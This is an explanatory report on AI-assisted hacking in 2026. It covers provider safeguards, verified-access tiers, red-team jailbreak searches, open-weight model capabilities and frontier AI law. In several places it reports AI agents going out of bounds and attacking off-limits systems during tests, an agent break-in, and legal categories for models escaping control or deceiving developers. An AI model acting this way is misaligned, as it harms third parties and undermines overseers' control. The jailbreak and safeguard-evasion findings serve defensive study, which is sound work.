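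GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach it. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all internal work in which the model used tools, and required the model to pass behavioural tests before staff could use it widely. OpenAI then judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and released the model on 3 September, less than a month after it announced the delay.

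The classification requires judgement, since reasonable people can disagree about what counts as "many" or "hardened". OpenAI's experts supervised GPT-6 Astra while it attacked a widely used browser without guidance. It built a working attack on a version that lacked some protections in 29 hours, and adapted it to the official release in another 12. But Irregular, which tested the model separately, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. It also set the threshold, assessed the model, decided that its own safeguards were good enough, and stood to earn money from the release.

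eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in August that its safety rulebook was out of date, and that the company was rewriting it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", including one for hacking. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches that level if its help with high-impact attacks would be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company's tests use a lower alert threshold, which is meant to give it time to prepare before a model reaches the level. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had formal thresholds for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but not for hacking. It listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate and suggested releasing models with that ability in phases or tiers.

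The three companies could therefore label equally capable models differently, but by autumn 2026 they were handling their strongest models in similar ways. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that Google gave its new Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first in September, and that Anthropic reorganised its verification programme into three tiers a week later. In November, OpenAI required users to apply for access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised version of GPT-6 Astra that it also rates Critical. Later that month it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it also rates Critical, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

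### What verified users get

If a provider can't tell from users' requests whether they are security testers or attackers, it can try to verify their identities. In April 2026, OpenAI said it would extend its verification programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses the most sensitive capabilities.

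Verified users of GPT-5.5 could get more help finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking that a fix works. OpenAI still blocked requests for help stealing credentials, hiding inside a network or attacking other people's systems.

Since August, OpenAI has run two tiers. Daybreak Blue is meant for most defenders, while Daybreak Red gives approved customers specialised models for proving that flaws are exploitable and for more advanced research. OpenAI measured how many tasks its models completed with ordinary access and with Blue:

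| Model and type of task | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, proving that a flaw is exploitable | 5% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra, proving that a flaw is exploitable | 2.4% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, authorised test attacks | 8% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra, authorised test attacks | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, advanced hacking requests | 1.5% | 2% |

The last row comes from Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), which also reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Daybreak Red, answered 95% of the advanced requests. For the other tasks, professionals need Blue to get most of the model's usefulness.

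The argument for this arrangement is that verified users can be identified, usually have an employer, and can lose their access and reputation. Without it, defenders whose requests are refused may turn to a less careful provider.

Verification establishes who the user is, but not whether the owner of a particular system has given permission. A dishonest employee can pass the check, and so can a thief who takes over an approved account. OpenAI therefore requires individual members of Daybreak Blue to use stronger account security, and by default it accepts automated requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks. Forum sellers already advertise what they claim are verified accounts, which suggests that people want to buy them.

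A well-meaning user's agent can also attack the wrong system. OpenAI tested for this by giving GPT-6 Cyber a difficult task with systems nearby that were easy to break into but off limits. The model went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Riley. Staying in bounds protects third parties from accidents, but not from a user who lies about what is off limits.

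### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic went further in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, rather than releasing it to the public with some abilities blocked. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to help these organisations find and repair flaws in important software. Guru and colleagues say the programme also let Anthropic study the model's offensive abilities and design safeguards before attackers could use it.

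Restricted release is easiest to justify if defenders use their early access well, and the companies that had it found thousands of flaws in the first month. A flaw in a widely used operating system can put millions of people at risk, so giving the model first to the few organisations that maintain such software does more good than giving it to a few arbitrary companies.

A restricted release gives defenders only a short head start, because open-weight models have been catching up with leading closed ones within months. Many organisations are also slow to install fixes, so the head start protects people whose software updates automatically much more than people who have to install updates by hand.

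It also creates a group of insiders. Most small companies had no chance of joining Glasswing and could benefit only through their suppliers. Axios reports that OpenAI has tried to reach more companies this way by letting firms such as Accenture, IBM and Cisco build its security models into the products and services they sell. The dental wholesaler could then benefit without applying for access, but it would have to pay one of those firms.

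### What honest users complain about

Models from several leading AI companies often refuse defenders' requests, according to Axios. Testers routinely have to prove that a flaw is exploitable so that a client knows which of a hundred reported flaws to repair first. In the table above, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with ordinary access. It completed 92% in Blue, so it is able to do nearly all of them, and the safeguards probably account for most of the difference.

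OpenAI restricts such work on purpose, but for an unverified tester, the effect is the same as a very high false-positive rate. Before the launch, OpenAI said it expected the checks to cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and warned that they might also interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

Access to the best models is also unequal. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. TechRadar reported that the staggered release frustrated users, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised broader access soon. OpenAI also restricts access in places it considers high-risk. That may keep out some state hackers, but it also keeps out the people who defend hospitals and water systems there.

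A more basic objection is that private AI companies decide who counts as a defender. Large firms with compliance departments can easily document their work, but an independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains free software may have an equally good reason to test software and no official proof of it. The AI companies also have a commercial interest in these decisions. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both looking at ways to expand their own security products, so they may end up choosing which of their future competitors get the best models.

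Account review works better when a provider keeps and reads more of its customers' conversations, but this reduces their privacy. A security tester's conversations can include a list of a client's unrepaired flaws, which would be useful to an attacker. OpenAI has promised some customers that it won't retain their data. It says its newest monitoring system, which looks for agents acting outside their instructions, respects this promise, but that as a result it can't always explain in detail why it stopped a customer's work. Keeping less data limits what a leak could expose, but it also makes it harder for customers to contest a mistake.

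### Testing the safeguards before release

OpenAI attacks its own models to find weaknesses before users do. Part of this work on GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on AI chips and found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it took measures against them. According to the system card, four private companies also searched for jailbreaks that got past OpenAI's rules without reducing the model's abilities, and none found one.

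The second result is less reassuring because the internal search did find jailbreaks. OpenAI's own testers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which makes weaknesses easier to find. The outside testers could see less than that but more than an ordinary user, including which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. A failed search also shows only that the safeguards withstood that amount of effort, and criminals have more time and outnumber the testers.

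The four companies have worked with OpenAI over several releases, which gives them useful experience but also a business relationship to protect. Government testers are more independent. OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and AISI access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier specialised model, so they could examine its abilities and safeguards.

Newer models aren't always better protected. Mowshowitz reports that resistance to jailbreaks got worse in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and that OpenAI changed what the models refuse in high-risk cases to make up for some of the loss. OpenAI found the decline by testing, which is a point in favour of its process. But a good result for one model, such as GPT-6 Astra's 91.5%, may not hold for its successor.

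### How many attackers get through?

Ideally, we would know what share of malicious projects a provider misses in ordinary use and what share of honest users it blocks. Test scores don't provide these rates. OpenAI tests its screening on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline conversations and invented cases, and reports that the screening's reasoning model performs about as well as the one used with GPT-5.5. Such a test can show whether screening has improved, but not how often it fails in everyday traffic, where most conversations are much easier to judge.

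The layers fail often enough in real attacks to matter. The Russian espionage operation, the activist's break-ins and the thefts by ShinyHunters affiliates all involved models with usage policies, refusals and monitoring. Refusals did slow participants in RAND's trial. The agents that helped breach 14 companies also refused some requests, but most often for extortion, when the companies had already lost their data.

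Bans also tend to come late. Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 malicious actions by the 832 banned accounts in their study, or about 17 per account. The figure doesn't show how often Claude helped, and the average may be too high because the researchers chose accounts with detailed records. Still, some users were asking for help inside a victim's network before they were banned.

Two cases give some idea of the time involved. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic took ten days after detecting the group to trace the whole operation, and the attackers were already active before then. According to Anthropic, ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's stolen key for about three weeks and compromised a French retail chain with it. These are unusual cases that Anthropic chose to publish, so they can't be used to estimate an average. Some delay may also be worth accepting, because a provider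 that immediately closes the first account it notices may miss the group's other accounts.

Outside evidence could produce a better estimate. Security firms sometimes find records of AI use on attackers' own machines. If they identified 20 attackers this way and the provider had already banned 12 of them, the provider's detection rate for attackers of that kind would be about 60%. The rate for all attackers would probably be lower, because those careless enough to leave such records are also easier for the provider to catch. Authorised testers could also run mock attacks from ordinary accounts, without warning the provider's investigators, and record how many attacks the investigators caught and how long it took.

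### Why was there no misuse of the strongest models?

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, and credits safeguards that greatly reduce the models' ability to carry out harmful tasks. If the safeguards are the reason, this is the best available evidence that such safeguards work.

But attackers also had less opportunity. Mythos Preview became available about halfway through this period, and only to selected organisations, so restricted access alone could explain most of its clean record. Restricted access doesn't explain the record of Fable, which Anthropic sells to the public. Some attackers may not have wanted the strongest models, because Haiku, Sonnet and Opus cost less and were good enough to steal data from governments and large companies.

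The remaining possibility is that misuse took place and Anthropic missed it. A capable attacker who stays within plausible limits is the hardest kind to find. The restrictions also didn't prevent all prohibited use, as Anthropic found one case in which somebody was using a Fable or Mythos model's answers to train another model.

Prevention and restricted access probably explain more of the result than missed detection does, since Anthropic's monitoring caught a wide range of attackers on its other models. A count of blocked attempts would help to separate the explanations. The result would be strong evidence that the safeguards work if attackers had tried Fable thousands of times and given up, but weak evidence if almost nobody had tried.

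Many attackers who give up on a well-protected model will switch to another, and the campaign against print-management servers showed how much an open-weight model can do. Pushing attackers towards less protected models still helps victims, but only as long as those models are less capable.

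## What can be done about models that anyone can download?

Attackers who switch from a well-protected model to an open-weight one lose less capability than they used to. In 2026, the best open-weight models could do roughly what the best closed models could do four to seven months earlier. Nobody can withdraw a model once it has been published.

### Running a model without its provider

When a model runs on the user's own machine, its developer can't screen requests or ban accounts, because the requests never reach the developer's computers. AISI points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) also can never repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model, since anyone can keep a copy and pass it on. A downloaded model may still refuse some requests, but people who have the files can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse.

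A downloaded model also never changes, so an attacker can keep using the same setup for years, whereas a wrapper service may stop working when the model's provider improves its safeguards.

In return, the user has to find hardware. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion of these learned numbers, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion. At one byte per number, the models take up 320 and 2,800 gigabytes of memory, while an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32. GLM-5.3 would need at least three data-centre chips with 140 gigabytes each, and Kimi K3 would need at least 20. If each chip rented for $3 an hour, those minimums would cost $9 and $60 an hour, whether or not an agent was using the chips, so renting suits somebody who attacks many targets at once better than somebody who attacks one.

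Many users therefore let another company run the model for them, which brings back some of the oversight:

| Where the model runs | Who can read the requests | What the user has to arrange |
|---|---|---|
| A hosting company's service | The hosting company | An account and a harness |
| Rented machines | Normally only the user | Rental, installation and a harness |
| The user's own machines | Only the user | Hardware, electricity, installation and a harness |

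An attacker who uses a downloadable model also gets a weaker one. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best recorded result for an openly available model, but the leading closed models did better. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, so an attacker would have to supervise it more closely or risk it giving the attack away.

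### How far behind are they?

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI and finds that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

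AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the newest estimate of the lag, this time for Moonshot's next model. It compares the two models on three new cyber ranges with stronger security than the older ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so the lag was four months to the launch and five to the weights. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same while freely available models have become more capable.

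*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on a small company network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. With so few attempts, one model could easily be twice as reliable as the other and still get a similar score. As in AISI's earlier tests, the test networks had no active defenders.

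Each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. About 3 in 10 runs succeeded, so if that figure leaves out failed runs and they cost the same, each success would cost about $140, which would still deter hardly anyone.

How far open-weight models lag also depends on how reliable an attacker needs them to be. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones, a 32-step range, in 1 of 10 attempts. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish that range three months earlier. But Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older, while the best US models averaged 28.5. Open-weight models were therefore three months behind for an attacker who can tolerate nine failures in ten, and further behind for one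 who needs a dependable agent.

Kimi K3 did even worse at writing exploits. The test used 41 recent flaws in the software that Chrome uses to run web pages' code. The most serious outcome was running code of the attacker's choice, which the strongest models achieved for an average of 20 flaws and Kimi K3 achieved for none.

Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models have beaten it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, and somebody chooses to publish one as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026, it would be available between January and April 2027.

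### When second best is good enough

An attacker may not need the best model. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, evaluated models from several price ranges between January and July 2026. Its *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) found that cheaper models, including the open-weight GLM-5.2 and closed ones such as Grok 4.5, had become good at many hacking tasks. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, says in CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that users can afford to give these models more time, and that the models then "leapfrog the big frontier model". He says that half a year earlier, an open model would have got lost on a long task.

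Suppose a strong model costs $10 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while a cheap one costs $1 and succeeds 10% of the time. For the same $10, the cheap model gets ten attempts and has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But retries might not have helped Kimi K3 with the hardest exploits, since it never succeeded at any of them.

XBOW has an interest in this finding because its business depends on customers believing that AI models can hack. But it also has to choose models for its own product, so it has reason to measure them properly. AISI, which sells nothing, found a similar price advantage for tasks that both an open and a closed model could always solve. The claim that cheap models overtake expensive ones on harder tasks rests mainly on XBOW's testing.

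### What the lag is worth to defenders

The lag between hosted and downloadable models is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before an ability can no longer be withdrawn. While only hosted models have the ability, a provider can restrict it, monitor who uses it or switch it off.

This period can be short. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August 2026, four months after Project Glasswing gave defenders Mythos Preview. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), both models can build complete exploits by themselves. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also cite CAISI's separate finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight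 model at hacking.

Defenders can't use all of this time. If a small software company gets access to a strong model two months after the model's release, a five-month lag leaves the company three months to find and fix flaws in its software and get customers to install the fixes. Attackers also don't always wait for the open version; several of the 2026 campaigns ran on hosted models. The lag gives the most protection against abilities that providers have kept attackers from using.

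### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Before publishing a model, a developer can try to make it worse at hacking. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still above the 33% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

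Without filtering, the new model would have gained 57.5 points over Kimi K3. With filtering, it gained 48, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. If the score is the share of tasks solved, filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. An attacker who can retry may hardly notice the change, even though doubling the failure rate sounds more impressive than losing a sixth of the improvement.

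Most of the improvement probably survived because few of the skills used in hacking are specific to it. Writing an exploit requires reading unfamiliar code, working out how it handles unexpected input, and writing and debugging a program. A model that gets better at repairing software also gets better at all of these tasks.

How Moonshot built the model may also have limited what filtering could do. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes it as Kimi K3's base model with different later training, including much more reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for good results) across hundreds of fields. If so, the base model had already learned from any hacking material in Kimi K3's original training data. Filtering that original data might work better, but it would be expensive and might also remove knowledge that programmers need to write secure code.

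We can't tell from one test how much the filtering helped. The model might have lost points on the hardest tasks, which would matter a great deal, or evenly across easy and hard ones. Moonshot reported the scores itself, and Maier notes that nobody outside the company could check them until it released the weights. AISI then found that the published model was very capable and refused none of the hacking tasks, but that doesn't show how well an unfiltered version would have done.

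A better experiment would test both versions on the same ranges and measure how much defensive skill the filtering removed, and how much time and money a user would need to train the missing skills back in. If that took a weekend and a few hundred dollars, the filtering would stop only attackers who didn't try to retrain the model.

Moonshot's restraint also had limited effect because Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was already available. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, by contrast, had trained its model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. An attacker can pick whichever published model is better at hacking.

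### Before and after release

Testing is most useful before a model's weights are released, when the developer can still withhold them. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They reported that the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks. Moonshot released the weights on schedule anyway. Such a test can prevent harm only if the developer has decided in advance which results would make it delay. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a new voluntary US government review covers closed models but reportedly not open ones.

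Testers should also assume that users will remove a published model's refusals and improve its harness. AISI thinks its July tests slightly underestimated what open-weight models could do, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. A developer that discovers such an underestimate can tighten access to a model it hosts, but not to one whose files it has already released.

Staged release gives defenders some time with a model before everyone else gets it. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model under controlled conditions. Two weeks is enough to find many flaws, but seldom enough to fix them and get the fixes to customers. A developer could instead offer a model only as a hosted service for several months before publishing the weights. It would lose some of the attention and goodwill that come with being first, which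 helps explain why developers choose such short delays.

Z.ai also said it had built GLM-5.3 with screening for risky requests and monitoring of the model's work. Critics quoted by Baptista and Chen in Reuters object that such protections are harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model. The protections can still work on Z.ai's own service, and **hosting companies** could apply them too. A model as large as Kimi K3 needs so much hardware that most people will use it through a host, which can screen requests and ban customers just as the provider of a closed model can.

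Relying on hosts has a weakness because each sets its own rules, so a customer refused by one can try another. An attacker with enough money can also rent machines and run the model privately. A licence could require hosts to screen requests. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3 under a restrictive licence. But a licence is only useful against a company that can be identified, and an anonymous criminal will ignore it.

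Closed providers can also try to slow the spread of their models' abilities. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at exploits, because competitors can't copy answers about hacking if US providers block them. Epoch AI's figures fit this explanation. Since January 2026, open-weight models have been an average of four months behind in general ability, compared with Barry's figure of six to seven months for hacking.

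That difference is only suggestive, since one figure is an average over several months and the other describes a single model. Blocking answers also can't stop a developer from directly training a model to hack, as Z.ai did. Blocking them may gain providers a few months, but they can't count on it to keep other developers' models from gaining the same ability.

### Repairing software faster

Fixing software flaws faster protects people whichever model an attacker uses. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, publishes fixes in its public code before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from these fixes and built attacks on six recent releases. For about $1,000 of computing, it produced an attack that could read people's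 files and steal their saved passwords when they merely loaded a web page.

This was an experiment, and its low price would matter less if Mozilla shipped each fix to users as soon as the fix became public. Software projects could publish security fixes and the updates that contain them together, or close enough together that attackers have no time to exploit the gap. This is harder for projects that do all their work in public, and a rushed update may break something. But it is far easier than keeping every capable model out of criminals' hands, and it would also protect users from attackers who use closed models or no model at all.

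Much business software updates more slowly than a browser, so its users would stay exposed to such attacks for longer.

### Why publish such models at all?

Downloadable models also help defenders. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send a list of its unrepaired flaws to anyone outside. The hospital or bank can also adapt the model to its own systems, and no provider can change or withdraw the model during an investigation. Researchers also need access to the weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's.

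In July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agent after US models declined to help, according to Axios. Investigators have to study malicious code and reconstruct what an intruder did, and a cautious safeguard can misclassify this work as an attack. A victim may not have time to apply for verified access.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted models like Mythos, and argued that small security teams and developers of free software should have strong defensive tools too. Wider access would help Z.ai's business, just as restricted access helps Anthropic's and OpenAI's. But volunteers who maintain widely used software often have little money and no security department, and a cheap model may be the only one they can afford to run on every change to their code.

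Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Papadatos says in The Next Web's report that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

They are partly talking about different defenders. Hugging Face had engineers who could use an open-weight model during an emergency, but most small firms and many hospitals don't have such engineers.

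The case for publishing a model also depends on what people can already download. A model that is no better at hacking than existing open-weight models gives attackers little new, while defenders still benefit from a cheaper or more convenient tool. But once the first open-weight model reaches a new level of hacking ability, providers can no longer restrict access to that ability. A developer would therefore have much more reason to wait before publishing a model that could complete Zero Energy than before publishing another model at the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

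## What does the law require of AI providers, and what should it require?

When a provider bans a thief's account or delays releasing a dangerous model, it is usually following its own policy rather than a law. The law mostly requires large developers to prepare for catastrophes, and requires much less of them when a customer uses a model to steal from one company.

Take a theft from the dental wholesaler. The law could require the provider to assess beforehand whether its model could help with such a theft, to prevent it with safeguards, to monitor accounts for signs of it, to report it to the authorities, or to compensate the wholesaler afterwards. Existing laws impose these five duties unevenly:

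| Law | Status in December 2026 | Assess | Prevent | Monitor | Report | Compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes | Yes | For serious incidents | Yes | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes | As the developer's own plan promises | For critical incidents | Critical incidents, in 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Yes | As the plan promises | For critical incidents | Critical incidents, in 72 hours | No |
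| Illinois' SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Yes, with outside audits from 2028 | As the plan promises | For critical incidents | Critical incidents, in 72 hours | No |
| China's generative AI rules | In force | Some services | Must act on illegal use it discovers | No general duty to watch for hacking | Yes | No |

A victim who wants compensation has to rely on the ordinary law of liability.

### The EU's rules for the most capable models

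The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can add others. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering.

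These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them a year later, including by demanding information and recalling models. The Commission acts through its AI Office and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess, including "cyber offence", the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by making them much easier for malicious people to carry out. An attack can count even if a person directs it from start to finish. A single theft from a wholesaler would be too small to count, but thousands of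 such thefts made practical by a model might qualify.

The Code applies to models, not to the products built on them. It would therefore cover Grok's developer, but would not normally cover someone who only resells access to Grok under another name.

The Code also gives providers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 for other serious harm, such as damage to property.

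Developers who publish a model under a free and open licence are exempt from some of the AI Act's documentation requirements, unless the model has systemic risk. Moonshot and Z.ai would therefore have the same four duties as OpenAI for any model with systemic risk that they put on the EU market. But a recall can't remove copies that people have already downloaded, so the duty to assess matters most for open-weight models.

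### Does SB 53 cover a hack that a person directs?

In most cases, the law doesn't require AI providers to prevent hacking with their models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, focuses on "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve a frontier model, one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, doing one of a few listed things. The list includes a cyberattack only if the model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

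The Mexican government breaches clearly fail this test, because one operator directed every stage. The 2025 espionage campaign probably fails too, because people chose the targets and approved each break-in, which seems like meaningful involvement. The fully automated attack that Google reported in November 2026 could pass, but it would still have to involve a frontier model and threaten a billion dollars in losses.

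The definition doesn't specify what "meaningful" means or whose oversight counts. A prosecutor could argue that a thief who picks a target and then leaves the agent unattended isn't supervising it. But nothing in the text excludes a criminal's supervision, so an attack falls outside the definition if the attacker watches the agent closely, even though close supervision can make an attack more dangerous.

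If a person directs every step, a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon still meets the law's test, but one that gives expert help with a hack doesn't. The bill's findings do list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers from "malicious uses and malfunctions", so legislators had misuse in mind. A court might use the findings to interpret an unclear word, but it couldn't use them to remove the condition about human oversight.

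The money threshold also excludes most crime. A campaign that cost 1,000 small firms $100,000 each would reach only a tenth of the required $1 billion, even if a court treated it as a single incident and counted all the costs as property losses. A theft as large as Bybit's would meet the threshold, but the law would cover it only if an unsupervised model had carried it out.

The same definition limits reporting. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include actual harm from a catastrophic risk, certain thefts of model files, and some cases of a model escaping control or deceiving its developer. Banning an account for helping with an ordinary extortion attack fits none of these categories. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that amendments had narrowed some of them to incidents that result in harm.

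SB 53 may still apply to misuse indirectly. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. If a company promises in its plan to monitor for hacking, California's Attorney General could argue that breaking the promise breaks the law, though the company could reply that the promise went beyond catastrophic risk. The requirement to follow the plan makes voluntary promises more credible but also gives companies a reason to promise less.

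The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) also objects that the state has no routine way to check compliance and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

New York and Illinois have copied much of the California law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, so it has the same gap. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations, and creates an office to oversee developers, funded by the developers. Illinois goes further on checking developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the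 first state to require a yearly independent audit. The audits start in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

### Will a federal law replace the state rules?

The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws but hasn't been able to overturn them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. An executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. Another order, in June 2026, created a scheme for developers to show the government their models before release, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes is voluntary.

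The government has also used an older power, export controls, to block foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June 2026. Surnow reports that the order was so abrupt that Anthropic had to cut off access broadly, and criticises the government for not explaining its criteria. LawAI, a legal research institute, cites the episode as a reason to pass a proper federal law.

One of several proposals in Congress, the draft Great American AI Act published in June, would require licensed outside auditors to examine large developers every six months. It also drops the condition that catastrophic harm come from a single incident, so a campaign against many small victims could more easily count as catastrophic. In return, it would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate model development. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects the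 California, New York and Illinois laws to be the most affected. General laws would still apply, so a victim could still sue for negligence.

A related House bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. In mid-September, Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Senators were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*) notes that nobody had published its text. Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, described it as dealing with biological and nuclear threats, so it might not cover hacking.

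### The UK and China

In early 2025 the UK had a voluntary code on the security of AI systems. The *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, from the technology ministry (DSIT), repeated a promise to place binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

China's rules come closer to covering everyday misuse because they apply to illegal activity in general, not just catastrophes. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers a customer using its service for illegal activity must keep records, report to the authorities, and respond, for example by warning the customer or suspending the service. But the rules also require providers to police political content, and a reporting duty can harm users' privacy and freedom when a government defines illegality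 that broadly. The rules also don't address criminals abroad who download Chinese models.

### When the customer commits the crime

Suppose a thief uses an ordinary paid account to break into the dental wholesaler's ordering system. On the second day, the provider's software flags the account for apparent data theft and queues it for human review, but nobody opens the case. On the sixth day, the thief copies the customer records, and the wholesaler spends $100,000 on investigators, lawyers and letters to customers. The police never find the thief. Can the wholesaler make the provider pay?

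**Negligence** is the most natural claim. In the US, the wholesaler would have to show that the provider owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates.

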